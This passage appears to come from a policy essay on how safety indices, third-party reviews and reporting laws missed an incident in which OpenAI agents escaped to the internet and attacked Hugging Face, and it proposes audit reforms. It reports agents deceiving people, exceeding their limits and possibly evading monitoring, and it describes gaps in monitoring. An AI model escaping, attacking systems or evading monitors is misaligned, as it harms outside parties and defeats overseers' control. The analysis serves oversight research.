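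The AI Safety Index came slightly closer. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, only days after OpenAI's staff first saw agents reach the internet, but nobody had told its makers about this. OpenAI's survey answer about using a model widely before outside tests had finished gave reason to worry about internal use in general, but did not show that agents were already escaping.

OpenAI's system card might even have reassured a careful reader, because it stated that Sol could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish "against hardened targets". This may have been true, since Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target, Sol did not lead the attack, and OpenAI let some of the agents use far more computation for reasoning than its public products allow. The card also disclosed that Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. A scorer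 would have been right to reward these disclosures, but they described a released model under particular test conditions, and the danger came from a different model under different conditions.

Government testers had useful evidence of what OpenAI's models could do. In April the UK institute had reported that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take an expert 20 hours. Readers of that report knew that OpenAI's models might be able to break into a real company, but not whether OpenAI could contain them. The US government's request in June didn't address containment either, since it restricted which customers could use GPT-5.6 and not what OpenAI did with its models internally.

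METR gave the best warning. In its May report, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months. It had also found, as it told its supporters in June, that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, and that the quality of companies' monitoring varied. The attack fitted this pattern closely. According to Forlini, OpenAI's agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time for tasks that might have been impossible. But METR's warning covered four companies and gave no date, so nobody could have known from it to stop a particular test.

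METR's review of Sol is more awkward for supporters of private access. METR cited OpenAI's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments" as one reason for reassurance, one day before OpenAI's staff let the test continue despite an alert. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored agents on its coding platform but by default did not monitor models being evaluated, which ran on a separate system. METR could therefore have been right about the monitoring it knew of while the agents were misbehaving elsewhere. METR said that OpenAI had shared some internal incidents, but not whether they included the escape in late May. It also warned that a review before release couldn't establish whether models were learning to evade monitoring.

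The legal channels could have produced reports before the main attack began on 8 July if they had covered near misses. Suppose the laws of all three states had been in force, they and the EU Code had required a report on any agent that reached the internet without permission, and each deadline had run from the alert on 27 June. Reports would have been due in New York and Illinois by 30 June, in the EU by 2 July and in California by 12 July. Only California's deadline would have fallen after the attack began. A report on the escape in late May would have been due before the attack under any of these rules.

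The actual rules are much narrower. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said the version the legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack, but the final version did not. Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Sol's involvement might mean the rules cover the incident, but the report would still have come after the attack.

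So METR's access could reveal the general risk, but no channel at the time was sure to reveal the specific one. Even an early report might not have been enough. OpenAI's on-call staff knew more than any regulator would have, and they decided the test could continue. A regulator would have needed the authority to demand a pause and someone able to recognise that two sightings a month apart were connected.

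### Combining private evidence with public answers

Several proposals would keep sensitive evidence private while letting the public learn what it showed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give full reports to company boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and to publish a summary or a redacted version. Each public version would state the audit's scope, its conclusions and, using the assurance levels, how much confidence readers can place in those conclusions.

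They also want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one of them fails. This would have been valuable in June. If METR's reassurance had explicitly depended on OpenAI monitoring every system where agents ran, OpenAI would have had to confirm that it did, or METR would have had to withdraw the finding. But somebody has to notice that an assumption has failed, and the company will usually be the first to know.

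A summary's quality depends on the reviewer who writes it, so Brundage and colleagues propose public assessments of auditors' work. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a lenient auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies.

Outsiders can also check what a company redacts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions about the Hugging Face attack, except where they note otherwise. Such a statement lets readers trust a redacted document without seeing the missing text.

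But it can't make up for a narrow scope. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it could not explain why OpenAI had not acted on the escape in late May. A reviewer should also publish what it asked to examine and what the company refused. Readers would lose little if Northlake blacked out the name of a server, but they would need to know if it had refused to hand over the records for May.

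The indices could reward this kind of checking. The STREAM standard for biology tests already gives credit when an independent party has seen a hazardous detail and vouches for it. Stanford could adopt the same principle by replacing some of its indicators on reproducibility, which almost no company satisfies, with questions such as these:

- Did an independent reviewer see the full results, and for which model?
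- Could the reviewer publish its conclusions without the company's approval?
- Has the reviewer stated whether any redaction affected those conclusions?
- Did the company have a more capable model in internal use at the time?

METR clearly answers the second question in its review of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text, and OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion based on non-public information. METR says this process changed none of its conclusions. An answer to the last question would have been the most useful in June, and a company could give one without naming the model or describing its capabilities.

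Companies could game these indicators too. Northlake might show everything to a friendly consultant who had never tested a frontier model. To prevent this, the index could accept answers only from reviewers with relevant experience or accreditation.

METR has also proposed that companies systematically log cases in which agents clearly defy their developers or users, and open the most serious to deeper investigation, The Decoder reports. An index could check whether a company keeps such a log and whether an outsider has read it. It should not give points for few recorded incidents, because a company with poor monitoring would record very few. METR made a similar point about Sol, saying that it may become more worried if future models appear to misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.
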